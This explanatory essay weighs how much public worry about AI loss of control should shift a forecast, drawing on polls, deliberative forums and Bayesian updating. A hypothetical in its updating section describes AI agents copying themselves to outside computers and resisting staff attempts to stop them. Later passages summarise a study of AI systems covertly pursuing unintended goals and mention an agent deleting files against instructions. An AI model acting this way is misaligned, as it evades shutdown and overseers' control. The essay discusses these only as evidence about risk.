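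Almost everyone who gives a single probability of AI catastrophe lacks expertise in at least one part of the estimate, and changing one part can change the result a lot. For example, a computer scientist might put the chance of sufficiently capable AI at 50 percent, the chance that such AI would tend to escape control at 20 percent, and the chance that people would then deploy it recklessly enough to cause a catastrophe at 30 percent. Multiplying the three gives 3 percent. If a specialist in industrial accidents told her that the last figure should be 90 percent, the result would be 9 percent, even though nothing about the technology had changed.

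For forecasts of what AI will be able to do, a novice should trust specialists over the public but assume that even specialists may underestimate how fast AI will improve. No group has earned the same trust on the risk of catastrophe. People who cite "the experts" on that risk should say which experts they mean, because one reasonable choice of group can give an answer of 5 percent and another 25 percent.

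### Weaker AI, worse effects

The public expects AI to progress more slowly on software tasks than experts do, but is less optimistic about its effects. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to manage software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 percent success, by 2030. The median member of the public expected this in 2037. The institute also found that 42 percent of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters.

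Other surveys show the same pattern. Brauner and colleagues found that AI experts considered the developments in the study's scenarios more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more useful. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the views of the researchers they surveyed with those of the British public in a 2023 survey. Only 9 percent of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public, though the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later.

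Experts expect AI to become powerful sooner than the public does, but on the whole they are more positive about it. If the public were worried because it expected extremely powerful AI, experts should be more worried. The public's worry therefore doesn't seem to come from a prediction about how capable AI will become.

This argument is about groups and may not hold for individuals. Within the public, the people who expect the fastest progress might also be the most frightened. LEAP's data could be used to test this, because the same people answer its questions about progress and about effects. A median forecast also leaves out the worst outcomes people think are possible. Someone who expects slow progress may still be very worried about a one-in-ten chance of fast progress.

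The public expected weaker AI than the experts did and thought a major disaster much less likely, so its pessimism does not come from expecting more disasters. Several beliefs could explain why the public was still less hopeful about the result.

Some people doubt that AI will do them much good. In the British survey, 36 percent of people did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of the AI researchers. People who expect little benefit from AI can reasonably reject it even if they don't think it is very dangerous. The two groups also weigh the same facts differently. In Brauner and colleagues' study, experts gave risk only a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave it half as much. A member of the public and an expert could therefore agree on how risky and how useful something was and still reach different verdicts.

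People may also expect gradual harms that would never count as a disaster, such as a teenager talking only to a chatbot. They can worry about such harms without expecting superhuman machines. In the LEAP survey, 39 percent of the public thought AI would make people worse at difficult decisions. About two-thirds thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and nearly the same share of experts agreed.

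Experts and the public may also disagree about AI because they expect to benefit from it differently. An AI researcher can expect good pay and interesting work from the technology, while a call-centre worker may expect to lose her job to it. Both could be right about their own futures and still give opposite answers about AI in general. Most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed were themselves concerned that some people would gain much more than others.

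Finally, people may distrust those who will use AI more than they fear the AI. A health insurer can do a lot of harm with a mediocre program that wrongly rejects claims, especially if nobody checks its decisions. People who expect this have more reason to worry if they think the technology is poor. Some specialists share this concern, including one researcher in the 2024 survey who dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence but worried about people using AI that is much more "stupid" for their own benefit.

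Distrust of the people in charge is the only one of these beliefs that has much to do with loss of control. The others would be just as reasonable if no AI system could ever escape. Even distrust explains a fear of bad decisions better than a fear of extinction, because a program that can't read a claim form properly isn't capable of causing extinction. For distrust of careless companies to become a fear for human survival, people must also believe that the technology will become very powerful, and the public's forecasts have been weakest on this point. Many of the 73 percent may have taken that belief from company leaders and researchers, or may mean only that they can't rule it out.

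Anyone who uses public worry as evidence of danger also has to decide what to do with the public's forecasts of AI progress. Taken at face value, these are reassuring, because the public expects slow progress and experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is about five times less likely if progress is slow. The public's forecasts have been so inaccurate that it is reasonable to ignore them, but then we need a reason to trust the same people about human survival when we don't trust their forecasts about a mathematics test. The best reason available is their experience of employers and companies, which is evidence about how people will deploy AI but not about how powerful it will become.

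## Ask people again after they have learned and deliberated

People who answered Quinnipiac's question about human survival had a few seconds to think and nobody to consult. If they spent a weekend reading about AI, questioning experts and discussing it with strangers, some of them would probably answer differently, and their new answers might be better evidence. Researchers have run several such exercises on AI since 2023, but hardly any covered human survival.

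### How a deliberative poll and a citizens' assembly work

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll* in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about a subject if it had time to study it. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, organisers first survey a random, representative sample. They give participants balanced briefing material, bring them together in small groups, and let them put questions to experts who disagree with each other. Then they repeat the survey. Participants don't have to reach a verdict. Organisers often also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, because opinion may change during the same weeks for other reasons.

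A *citizens' assembly* also starts with a lottery, but its members write recommendations together. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. 734 people filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of these by lot, adjusting the odds so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. On the first day, members heard a lecture on how AI works and talked to politicians. On the second, they questioned more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues. They cut these to five on the third day, and on the fourth they wrote proposals and voted on them.

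People invited by lottery can still decline to attend. Only about one in 40 of the Swiss who received a letter volunteered, and the volunteers were more educated than the others who had filled in the questionnaire. The weighted draw corrected for education but couldn't correct for an unusual interest in AI.

### When a change of mind is evidence

People may change their minds because they learned something, because a speaker was charming, or because everyone else at the table disagreed with them. If liberals and conservatives move in the same direction, party loyalty is unlikely to be the cause. But a misleading briefing would also move them together, so we need to know their reasons. Someone who says "the engineer admitted that nobody has tested the off switch under load" has given a reason others can check. Her reason is stronger if she still holds it after hearing the best reply from someone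 who really believes the opposite.

People may change their minds for poor reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites one study in which people changed their opinions more after statements backed by reasons, and another, with 65 participants, in which personal experiences had a significant effect. A story about a frightening chatbot could change many minds in a small group even if most chatbots don't behave that way.

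If experts wrote the briefing, a shift in participants' views towards the experts' views is weak evidence that the experts are right. Participants who trusted the briefing would move closer to the experts whether the experts were right or wrong, so the shift adds little to what we could have learned by asking the experts directly.

Organisers could reduce this problem by giving half the groups a briefing by researchers who fear loss of control and the other half a briefing by researchers who don't, then letting every group question both teams. The closer the two halves were in their final views, the less those views would depend on who wrote the briefing. A large gap would mean that the exercise had mainly measured the effect of the briefings.

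### A weekend on chatbots

The largest of these exercises on AI took place in October 2023, when Stanford researchers and Meta held deliberative polls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were interested in taking part. Of these polls' participants, 1,545 spent a weekend in online discussions, and another 1,108 answered the surveys before and after without deliberating. Advisers had vetted the briefing, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users. Software ran the discussions and prompted people who had not spoken.

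These are some of the results for the 393 American participants.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thought AI has a positive impact | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot | 59.5% | 71.3% |
| Knew what it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| Knew what kind of data language models train on | 19.5% | 24.4% |
| Opposed letting people use chatbots in any legal way they like | 29.8% | 37.4% |

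Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries, by 4 to 9 percentage points. They had also heard about AI's problems, and in Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. Americans also became less willing to let users do whatever they like with a chatbot.

Learning is only one possible cause of the warmer feelings. Many participants tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys and may have enjoyed it. The figures also compare participants' later answers with their earlier ones, so a change is evidence that deliberation had an effect only if it is larger than the change in the control group.

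Some groups moved apart. Brazilian men became more favourable to humanlike chatbots and Brazilian women less so, which widened the gap between them from 7 to 14 points. In general, though, people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't moved closer together.

The briefing contained the answers to all the knowledge questions, but after the weekend half of the Americans still couldn't say what a hallucination was, and three-quarters didn't know what data language models train on. People can form a sensible opinion in a weekend about whether a chatbot should admit to being a machine, but most probably need longer to judge whether a future system could evade its overseers.

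### Seven exercises, and how little they covered loss of control

Britain's People's Panel on AI met during the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes a plan to select 12 members of the public at random, and 11 took part. They attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events about AI, talked to experts and tried out AI tools. Their seven recommendations included a global governing body and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which investigators could open when something went wrong. Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) reports that members wanted to hear more at the summit about present harms and about practical ways to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. One facilitator, quoted by the AI Fringe, had the impression that a number of the 11 members left with fewer fears.

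In Belgium, 60 people chosen by lot met over three weekends in early 2024. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union published their report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). It contains nine messages, one of which calls for a "human in the loop". Members also argued that every profession must keep enough knowledge to take over when AI systems fail, for example in a cyberattack or a power cut. Few other points from any of the panels bear directly on loss of control. This one is also specific enough to check, since an inspector could switch off a hospital's scheduling system for a day and see whether the staff could cope.

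The Swiss assembly had the most freedom to choose its own subjects. In the survey beforehand, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When the 40 members picked their five main issues, they chose the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human creations, and responsible practices. They addressed control in the preamble to their report, where they called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. Perhaps uncontrollable AI seemed less pressing when weighed against other subjects. But members had also heard politicians discuss digital sovereignty and data security on their first day, which may have influenced their choices. On average, the 39 who completed an exit survey said they had become more favourable to AI.

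A forum in November 2025 was closer to the subject because it was about AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part, and that independent organisations vetted the briefing. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they were more open to letting agents act by themselves if users had to give final approval. Their answer depends on the approval step working, which people who fear loss of control doubt.

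Two other American exercises had narrower subjects. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on a Colorado law about automated decisions in areas such as housing and health care. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that residents of Snohomish County, Washington, approved 35 recommendations on how their county government should use AI.

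| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Was loss of control on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 | How chatbots should treat users | No |
| People's Panel, Britain, 2023 | 11 | Governing AI | Not as a separate topic |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | AI in the European Union | Only through human oversight |
| Colorado law, United States, 2025 | 254 | Automated decisions | No |
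| AI agents, United States and India, 2025 | 503 | What agents should do | Only through users' approval |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Members chose | In the preamble |
| Snohomish County | 40 | The county's own use of AI | No |

So none of these exercises shows how the 73 percent figure would change if respondents studied the question they had answered. People who became more positive about chatbots could also have become more afraid of superhuman AI, but they weren't asked about it. A future assembly may fill this gap. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes one on how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

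### Who controls the agenda

Critics of such panels say the organisers largely decide the result when they choose the question. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, make this case against the Belgian panel, which they watched in person. They describe AI demonstrations that resembled a trade show and argue that the organisers' framing led citizens towards recommendations that largely matched existing European policy, including more investment in the technology. "Citizenwashing" is their word for using a panel to make a decision look as if the public had asked for it.

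The Belgian members did depart from official policy in places. According to a notice from Press Club Brussels, European policy did not sufficiently reflect their concerns about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. Petit and Oleart accept that agreement with policy is not a fault in itself, but they object that technology companies had already shaped the policy. To show that the framing changed the outcome, someone would have to run a second panel with a different framing and compare the two.

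Deliberation researchers try to limit the organisers' influence by having outsiders vet the briefing and by inviting experts who disagree with each other. In the Meta forum, participants also wrote their own questions for the experts. But Meta chose the countries, and the central question was how chatbots should engage with users. A participant who thought companies shouldn't build more powerful AI at all would have had trouble finding a proposal to support.

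### An evening at Harvard

One study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, did ask people about extinction before and after a public lecture. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026 to about 180 people. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed his argument for 35 minutes with Kestin, a physicist who raised objections, and took audience questions for another 13.

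The comparison uses matched answers from 89 people who completed both surveys. About half worked outside universities, and nearly half said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts. The question was about the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies go ahead largely unimpeded.

The average answer, estimated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median makes the change look larger because it moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93 to 96 percent.

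| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, which we would expect whether the arguments they were hearing for the first time were good or bad, since they wouldn't yet know the replies to bad ones. The experts may have known the replies, but only two of them changed their answers, so we can learn very little from their average. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have been more willing to say they had known little.

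Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. Kestin and Soares interpret the general link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but an hour with a fluent speaker can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

About half of this self-selected audience is missing from the matched results. Kestin raised counter-arguments, but nobody defended them as their own view, and the speaker helped to write the study. A better test would randomly assign similar newcomers to hear either Soares or an equally good sceptic. If the sceptic lowered their estimates by 12 points, we would know that newcomers tend to follow whichever speaker they hear.

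### When learning made people more doubtful

Scientists and officials often expect the public to become calmer as it learns more. In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" about whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Anyone could attend the meetings, and nearly 37,000 people returned questionnaires, most of them hostile to the crops. The organisers had expected many campaigners to attend, so they also recruited 77 people who weren't active in the controversy. These people met in ten small groups, spent two weeks learning about the subject, and then met again.

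The participants became more willing to accept that the technology might bring some benefits, particularly in medicine and for poor countries. But they also became more doubtful about the technology overall, and more convinced that nobody knew enough about its long-term effects on health. So ignorance doesn't explain all public worry, and more information won't necessarily remove it.

This doesn't show that the worry was correct. After studying the subject, people moved away from what now looks like the right answer on the safety of GM food. They were also doing their own research in a country whose newspapers had warned of "Frankenstein foods" for years. Seventy-seven people with no control group are weak evidence, and independent evaluators found that the open meetings had attracted people more hostile to GM crops than the general public.

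If an assembly on loss of control became more worried, its members might have discovered a real weakness in the case for safety. They might also have learned how much is still unknown, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that disaster is likely.

### Whether discussion makes groups more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of deliberation on this point, argues that people who lean one way usually lean further that way after talking to each other, which psychologists call *group polarisation*. In a worried group, more people know reasons to worry than reasons for calm, so members hear more reasons to worry. They also want to be liked, and they become more confident when others agree with them. In 2005, Sunstein and two colleagues brought together small groups of liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives from Colorado Springs to discuss subjects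 such as climate change. Most groups became more extreme, even in their members' private answers.

Fishkin and other deliberation researchers reply that the Colorado groups were like-minded by design and had neither balanced briefings nor opposing experts. In deliberative polls, organisers mix people with different views and don't press them to agree. *DeliberationBench* reports that such polls can significantly reduce polarisation over complicated policies, though the finding doesn't extend to symbolic issues tied to people's identity. For most Americans, AI is probably still a complicated policy issue rather than a symbolic one, but the growing gap between liberals and conservatives suggests this could change.

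*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which discussion brought the most extreme opinions within each group closer together. That is encouraging, but it doesn't fully answer Sunstein's concern that discussion can make groups more extreme. If three people rate their worry at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 before a discussion and all say 9 afterwards, they have converged and also become more extreme.

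Random selection helps less on AI than on a subject that divides the public evenly. If 73 percent of people are concerned about human survival, about nine in ten randomly chosen groups of ten will start with a worried majority. Sunstein would then predict a rise in worry whether or not AI is dangerous, so a rise would be weak evidence. A fall would be more informative, unless the briefing was one-sided. Organisers could test for polarisation by making some groups mostly worried and others mostly calm. If both moved in the same direction, polarisation would not explain the shift.

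### Whether 40 people are enough

Most of the panels were too small to show what a whole country would think after deliberating. If half of a 40-member assembly supports something, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, even if the members are a perfect random sample. For the 393 Americans in the Meta forum, the margin would be about five points. The true margins are wider, because members of the same small group don't make up their minds independently.

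Deliberation researchers can answer this objection for deliberative polls by recruiting more people, as Stanford did. For assemblies, they usually reply that the aim is to produce well-considered proposals rather than to estimate a percentage. That reply is sound as long as nobody quotes the assembly's vote as a poll. The Belgian panel's advice that people keep enough skill to take over when a system fails would be just as good if only one of the 60 members had thought of it.

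## Work out how far to change your mind

A forecaster thinks there is a 5 percent chance that loss of control is a serious danger, meaning that it will probably end in catastrophe unless AI companies change course. She then reads a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of Americans are concerned about human survival. To revise her estimate, she has to decide how probable such a result would be if the danger were serious, and how probable it would be if it were not. Nobody has measured either probability, so the numbers below are illustrations. Choosing them is still useful, because she has to state how she thinks Americans would have answered if the technology were safe.

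### Three updates from the same starting point

A probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the forecaster thinks a poll had an 80 percent chance of finding this much concern if the danger is serious, and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. (These are the chances of the poll result, not the shares of people who would worry.) She sets the second figure that high because dislike of AI, distrust of big companies and party loyalty would make people worry about AI even if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.33. Multiplying her odds by this ratio gives 1.33 to 19, a probability of about 6.6 percent.

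Suppose she then hears from people with direct experience. Engineers at three companies, who have not spoken to each other, describe AI agents that copied themselves to outside computers during ordinary work and kept running for days while staff tried to stop them. She thinks there was a 60 percent chance of hearing such a report by now if the danger is serious, and only a 5 percent chance if it isn't. The ratio is 12, so her estimate rises from 5 to about 39 percent, a much larger change than the national poll produced.

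A deliberated judgement falls in between. Nobody has held a deliberative poll on loss of control, but she can imagine one in which most participants were still worried after questioning experts on both sides. She gives that result a 70 percent chance if the danger is serious and 40 percent if it isn't, since good answers should calm some people if AI is safe. The ratio is 1.75, which raises a probability of 5 percent to about 8.4 percent.

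Multiplying the three ratios together would wrongly treat the pieces of evidence as independent, and would give a ratio of 28 and a probability of about 60 percent. The deliberators come from the same public as the poll's respondents, and they may have read about the engineers in their briefing.

### Which input matters most

The table shows the forecaster's new estimate when she changes one input at a time.

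| Evidence | Inputs as above | Certain to appear if the danger is serious | Half as likely to appear if it isn't | Starting from 1% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | 6.6% | 8.1% | 12.3% | 1.3% | 31% |
| Specific report | 39% | 51% | 56% | 11% | 80% |
| Deliberated judgement | 8.4% | 11.6% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 37% |

How far she moves depends mostly on how often the same evidence would appear if AI were safe. The probability of seeing the evidence if AI is seriously dangerous can't exceed 1, so even if serious danger were certain to alarm the public, the poll would raise her estimate only to 8.1 percent. The probability of a false alarm can vary much more. If reports like the engineers' had a 50 percent chance of appearing even when AI is safe, the ratio would fall from 12 to 1.2 and her estimate would be 5.9 percent, lower than her estimate after the poll.

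Researchers can roughly investigate that figure for reports. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users or developers did not intend, or showing related behaviour. They collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X, and an AI model picked out 183,420 that might describe such a case. A second model scored the evidence in each, and only 895, about one in 200, scored at least 5 out of 9. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored 5 and none scored 9. An unchecked complaint about a scheming chatbot should therefore have a ratio far below 12.

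The trend is better evidence than any single post. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while negative posts about AI in general rose by a factor of only 1.3. If growing alarm alone had caused the increase, the two should have risen at about the same rate. But more people were probably running AI agents by the end, which would also lead to more incidents. And small incidents could be common even if people never lose control of anything important.

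The forecaster's estimate after the poll depends mostly on her estimate before it. Two people who start at 1 and 25 percent and accept the same ratio will end up at 1.3 and 31 percent, so the poll can't settle their disagreement.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that extinction from AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to work out a rate. The inputs here have the same weakness, so it would be silly to report 6.6 percent as a finding. But we don't need exact inputs to judge whether the poll should take someone from 5 to 50 percent. That would require a ratio of at least 19, which means concern this high had at most about a one in 19 chance of appearing if AI were safe. Such a low chance is very hard to believe, since 93 percent of participants in one study reported some concern about genetically modified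 food, which most scientists consider safe.

### When you already know what the experts think

The forecaster may have already used some of the poll's evidence before she saw the poll. One piece of evidence *screens off* another when, once we know the first, learning the second would not change our estimate. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, there is a 90 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

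Expert opinion can act like the sprinkler. If Americans worry only because they have heard experts worry, anyone who already knows what the experts think learns nothing about AI from the poll. The forecaster's 5 percent is also the median estimate that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey for extinction or something similarly severe. If she took her figure from that survey, she has already taken the researchers' views into account.

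In *Experts* (2001), Goldman works out how much a follower's agreement adds to a leader's belief:

combined ratio = ratio for the leader's belief × (chance the follower agrees if the leader is right ÷ chance the follower agrees if the leader is wrong)

Followers who copy blindly or disagree only at random are as likely to agree with the leader when he is wrong as when he is right, so the combined ratio is just the leader's. A follower adds evidence only if he is more likely to reject the leader's view when it is wrong than when it is right.

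We therefore want to know whether the public accepts sound expert warnings more often than unsound ones. If people accept 80 percent of sound warnings and 72 percent of unsound ones, the poll has a likelihood ratio of 1.11 for someone who already knows the experts' views, which raises a probability of 5 percent to 5.5 percent. Past cases don't clearly show that people can distinguish the two even that well. Most Americans skipped the swine flu vaccine in 1976, when the officials' alarm was mistaken, but most householders have also ignored sound warnings about radon.

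### When the intuition contains an argument

Some people who worry about AI could explain why. A common reason is that building something more capable than ourselves is dangerous, because it might outwit anyone who tried to stop it. A listener can examine this argument without counting how many people believe it.

The argument has some force, because a system that could predict its operators' moves would be harder to shut down. But capability alone doesn't make a system resist shutdown, and people decide what it can access. A chess program that beats every human player is no threat to anyone. The argument therefore needs two further premises: that developers can't reliably control what goals an AI system ends up with, and that they will give it real power anyway. Laboratory tests and companies' behavior can provide evidence about these premises. Once the forecaster has weighed all this, hearing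 the same argument from another million people shouldn't change her mind further.

Yudkowsky's main point is that someone who fully understands the arguments for a claim has little left to learn from who believes them. He pictures the claim's truth as producing the arguments, which then persuade experts. He accepts that authority always keeps some weight, because a good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and judging one step of an argument may take decades of experience. In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Another reader warned that audiences often think they understand a technical argument when they don't, which helps persuasive cranks.

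Even well-informed people struggle to judge arguments about AI risk. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters discussed such risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. The format may partly explain this. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament, one participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics, and another reader noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Even so, a reader who finds one side obviously right after an afternoon's reading should be suspicious of that feeling.

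These limits are a reason to keep giving some weight to people who have studied the subject. They are a much weaker reason to give weight to the 73 percent, because a typical poll respondent is no more likely than the forecaster to know about a missing piece of evidence.

### Why the public might deserve more weight

Expert opinion screens off public worry only if the experts have already taken account of what the public knows, and they may not have. About 42 percent of the experts in the tournament said they had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who read the same books and go to the same meetings can overlook the same things. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. They may have had good reasons in each case, but a gloomy outlook could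 also have raised all their estimates.

Experts also have interests. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero distinguishes having no good reason to think an expert is being sincere with us from having good reason to think the expert is insincere. He suspects that we are often in the first position, and it is certainly a common one with AI. A member of the public can't check a company's safety tests, but may be a reasonable judge of whether a business under pressure will do what it promised.

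It is best to apply that judgement to the part of the problem it concerns. The computer scientist in the earlier example, who put the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent, assumed a 30 percent chance that people would deploy capable AI recklessly. If widespread distrust of AI companies has a likelihood ratio of 2 on that question, the 30 percent rises to about 46 percent. Her estimate of the total risk then rises by about half, to 4.6 percent, without relying on the public's opinion of superhuman machines.

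A ratio of 2 may be too high. The Quinnipiac University Poll did not test whether AI company leaders deserved the distrust it found. If Americans would distrust the heads of careful companies almost as much, the ratio is close to 1.

### Why it might deserve less

One reason to use a lower ratio is that public opinion has followed changes in the evidence poorly. The growing gap YouGov found between liberals and conservatives suggests that at least one group was responding to something other than the danger, and the public underestimated AI's progress by more than the experts did. A skeptic can reasonably use probabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, which give a ratio of 1.07 and raise a 5 percent estimate to only 5.3 percent.

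The ratio could be below 1 for a forecast of what will eventually happen. If frightened voters get strict laws passed, and those laws work, high concern could be a sign that people are *less* likely to lose control. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the ratio is 0.86 and 5 percent falls to 4.3 percent. But the forecaster was asking how dangerous AI would be if companies carried on as they are, and a good law passed next year wouldn't change that. For her question, the ratio would be below 1 only if safe AI alarmed people more than dangerous AI does, which nobody has shown.

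A ratio between 1 and 1.5 seems right for the poll alone. Someone who had never heard what AI researchers think could use the top of that range, which would raise her estimate from 5 to 7.3 percent, while someone who follows the research should stay near the bottom.

### Which public beliefs deserve weight

Public beliefs about AI vary widely in quality. This list runs from the ones that deserve the most weight to the ones that deserve the least.

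1. First-hand reports of a particular harm or failure, once someone has checked them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can guarantee every report, but together they can reveal a problem that trials missed.
2. Accounts of how an organisation behaves from people who work in it or depend on it, such as drivers who know that no manager reads the files before approving a dismissal.
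3. Judgements about whether AI companies and regulators are trustworthy. People have relevant experience, but many would say the same about any large industry.
4. Views that people still hold after studying the subject and hearing the other side. The reasons they give usually matter more than the final vote.
5. General concern that AI could threaten human survival, including the 73 percent.
6. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and by what date. The public's have been further off than the experts'.
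7. Numerical probabilities of extinction. These depend far too much on the format of the question.

A belief can move up the list if somebody makes it more specific. "AI is out of control" is a general concern, but an engineer can investigate "the agent deleted my files after I told it not to." Most of the incidents the Loss of Control Observatory recorded this year came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The observatory relies on posts on X, so it misses anything that users don't notice or share, and it covers developers' experiences much better than hospital patients'.

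### Ways to get the sum wrong

The easiest mistake is to count a poll and the source of its respondents' opinions as two pieces of evidence. Suppose a reader gave the industry warnings that preceded September's Politico poll a ratio of 2, raising her estimate from 5 to 9.5 percent, and then gave the poll its 1.33, raising it to 12.3 percent. If the respondents were repeating the warnings, she should have stopped at 9.5. Counting each of the autumn's four polls at 1.33 would be worse, because it would raise an estimate of 5 percent to about 14 percent by counting much the same opinion four times.

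Several news reports can also come from a single source. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, based on findings that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's observatory had shared with *The Guardian*. Eastern Eye covered the observatory too, and the Centre also published the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues. Someone who came across the study and the coverage in all three newspapers would have seen one research group's work, not four separate confirmations that AI is misbehaving.

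People also tend to cite the public only when it agrees with them. A campaigner might quote the 73 percent and leave out the public's slow forecasts of AI progress, while an industry lobbyist does the reverse. Each figure may be accurate, but a listener who hears only one side's selection will be misled. A comment under *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about experiments on persuasion, recommends asking what led someone to report a piece of evidence. If a campaigner would have found an alarming poll to quote whatever Americans thought, his quoting one shows very little about their views. It helps to decide which question and pollster to rely on before seeing the result.

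The experiments discussed in that post concern the opposite mistake, treating weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Brown University (2011) describes how psychologists asked people how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that a bill offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who read nothing about the credit, even though other people who saw only that sentence rated it as a reason to expect more such cars. The small subsidy presumably made people think about how little was being done. In the same way, someone who hears "most Americans are worried" may find that weaker than she expected and become less concerned, although a ratio of 1.33 should have made her slightly more concerned.

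This reaction is sometimes reasonable. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) explains it as social reasoning. A listener who knows that a speaker wants to persuade her expects to hear his best evidence, so a weak point suggests that he has nothing better. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her co-authors give a Bayesian account of a similar effect, "damned by faint praise". If a job reference praises only a candidate's punctuality, the employer may conclude that there was nothing else to praise. But this inference depends on whether the speaker had the chance to say more. A campaigner who has an hour to argue that AI is dangerous and mentions only a poll gives his audience some reason for doubt. Quinnipiac set out only to measure opinion, so the lack of other evidence in its release is no reason to think none exists.

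## Decide what public views may settle in policy

The Quinnipiac poll should raise a forecaster's 5 percent estimate of the danger by at most about two percentage points. A legislator who reads the same poll has to decide what to allow, and she can't do that from a probability alone. She also needs to know how much risk people will accept, who would bear it and whether they agreed to it. Public opinion is part of the answer to these questions, even if the public knows very little about AI.

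### One probability, two decisions

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, divides the assessment of a hazard into three stages: identifying the hazard, estimating how much harm it could do and how likely that is, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. People can agree on the estimate and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. The students and League of Women Voters members who ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities also gave it the lowest estimate of yearly deaths. Better death statistics would hardly have changed their ranking, because they already believed nuclear power killed few people in a normal year.

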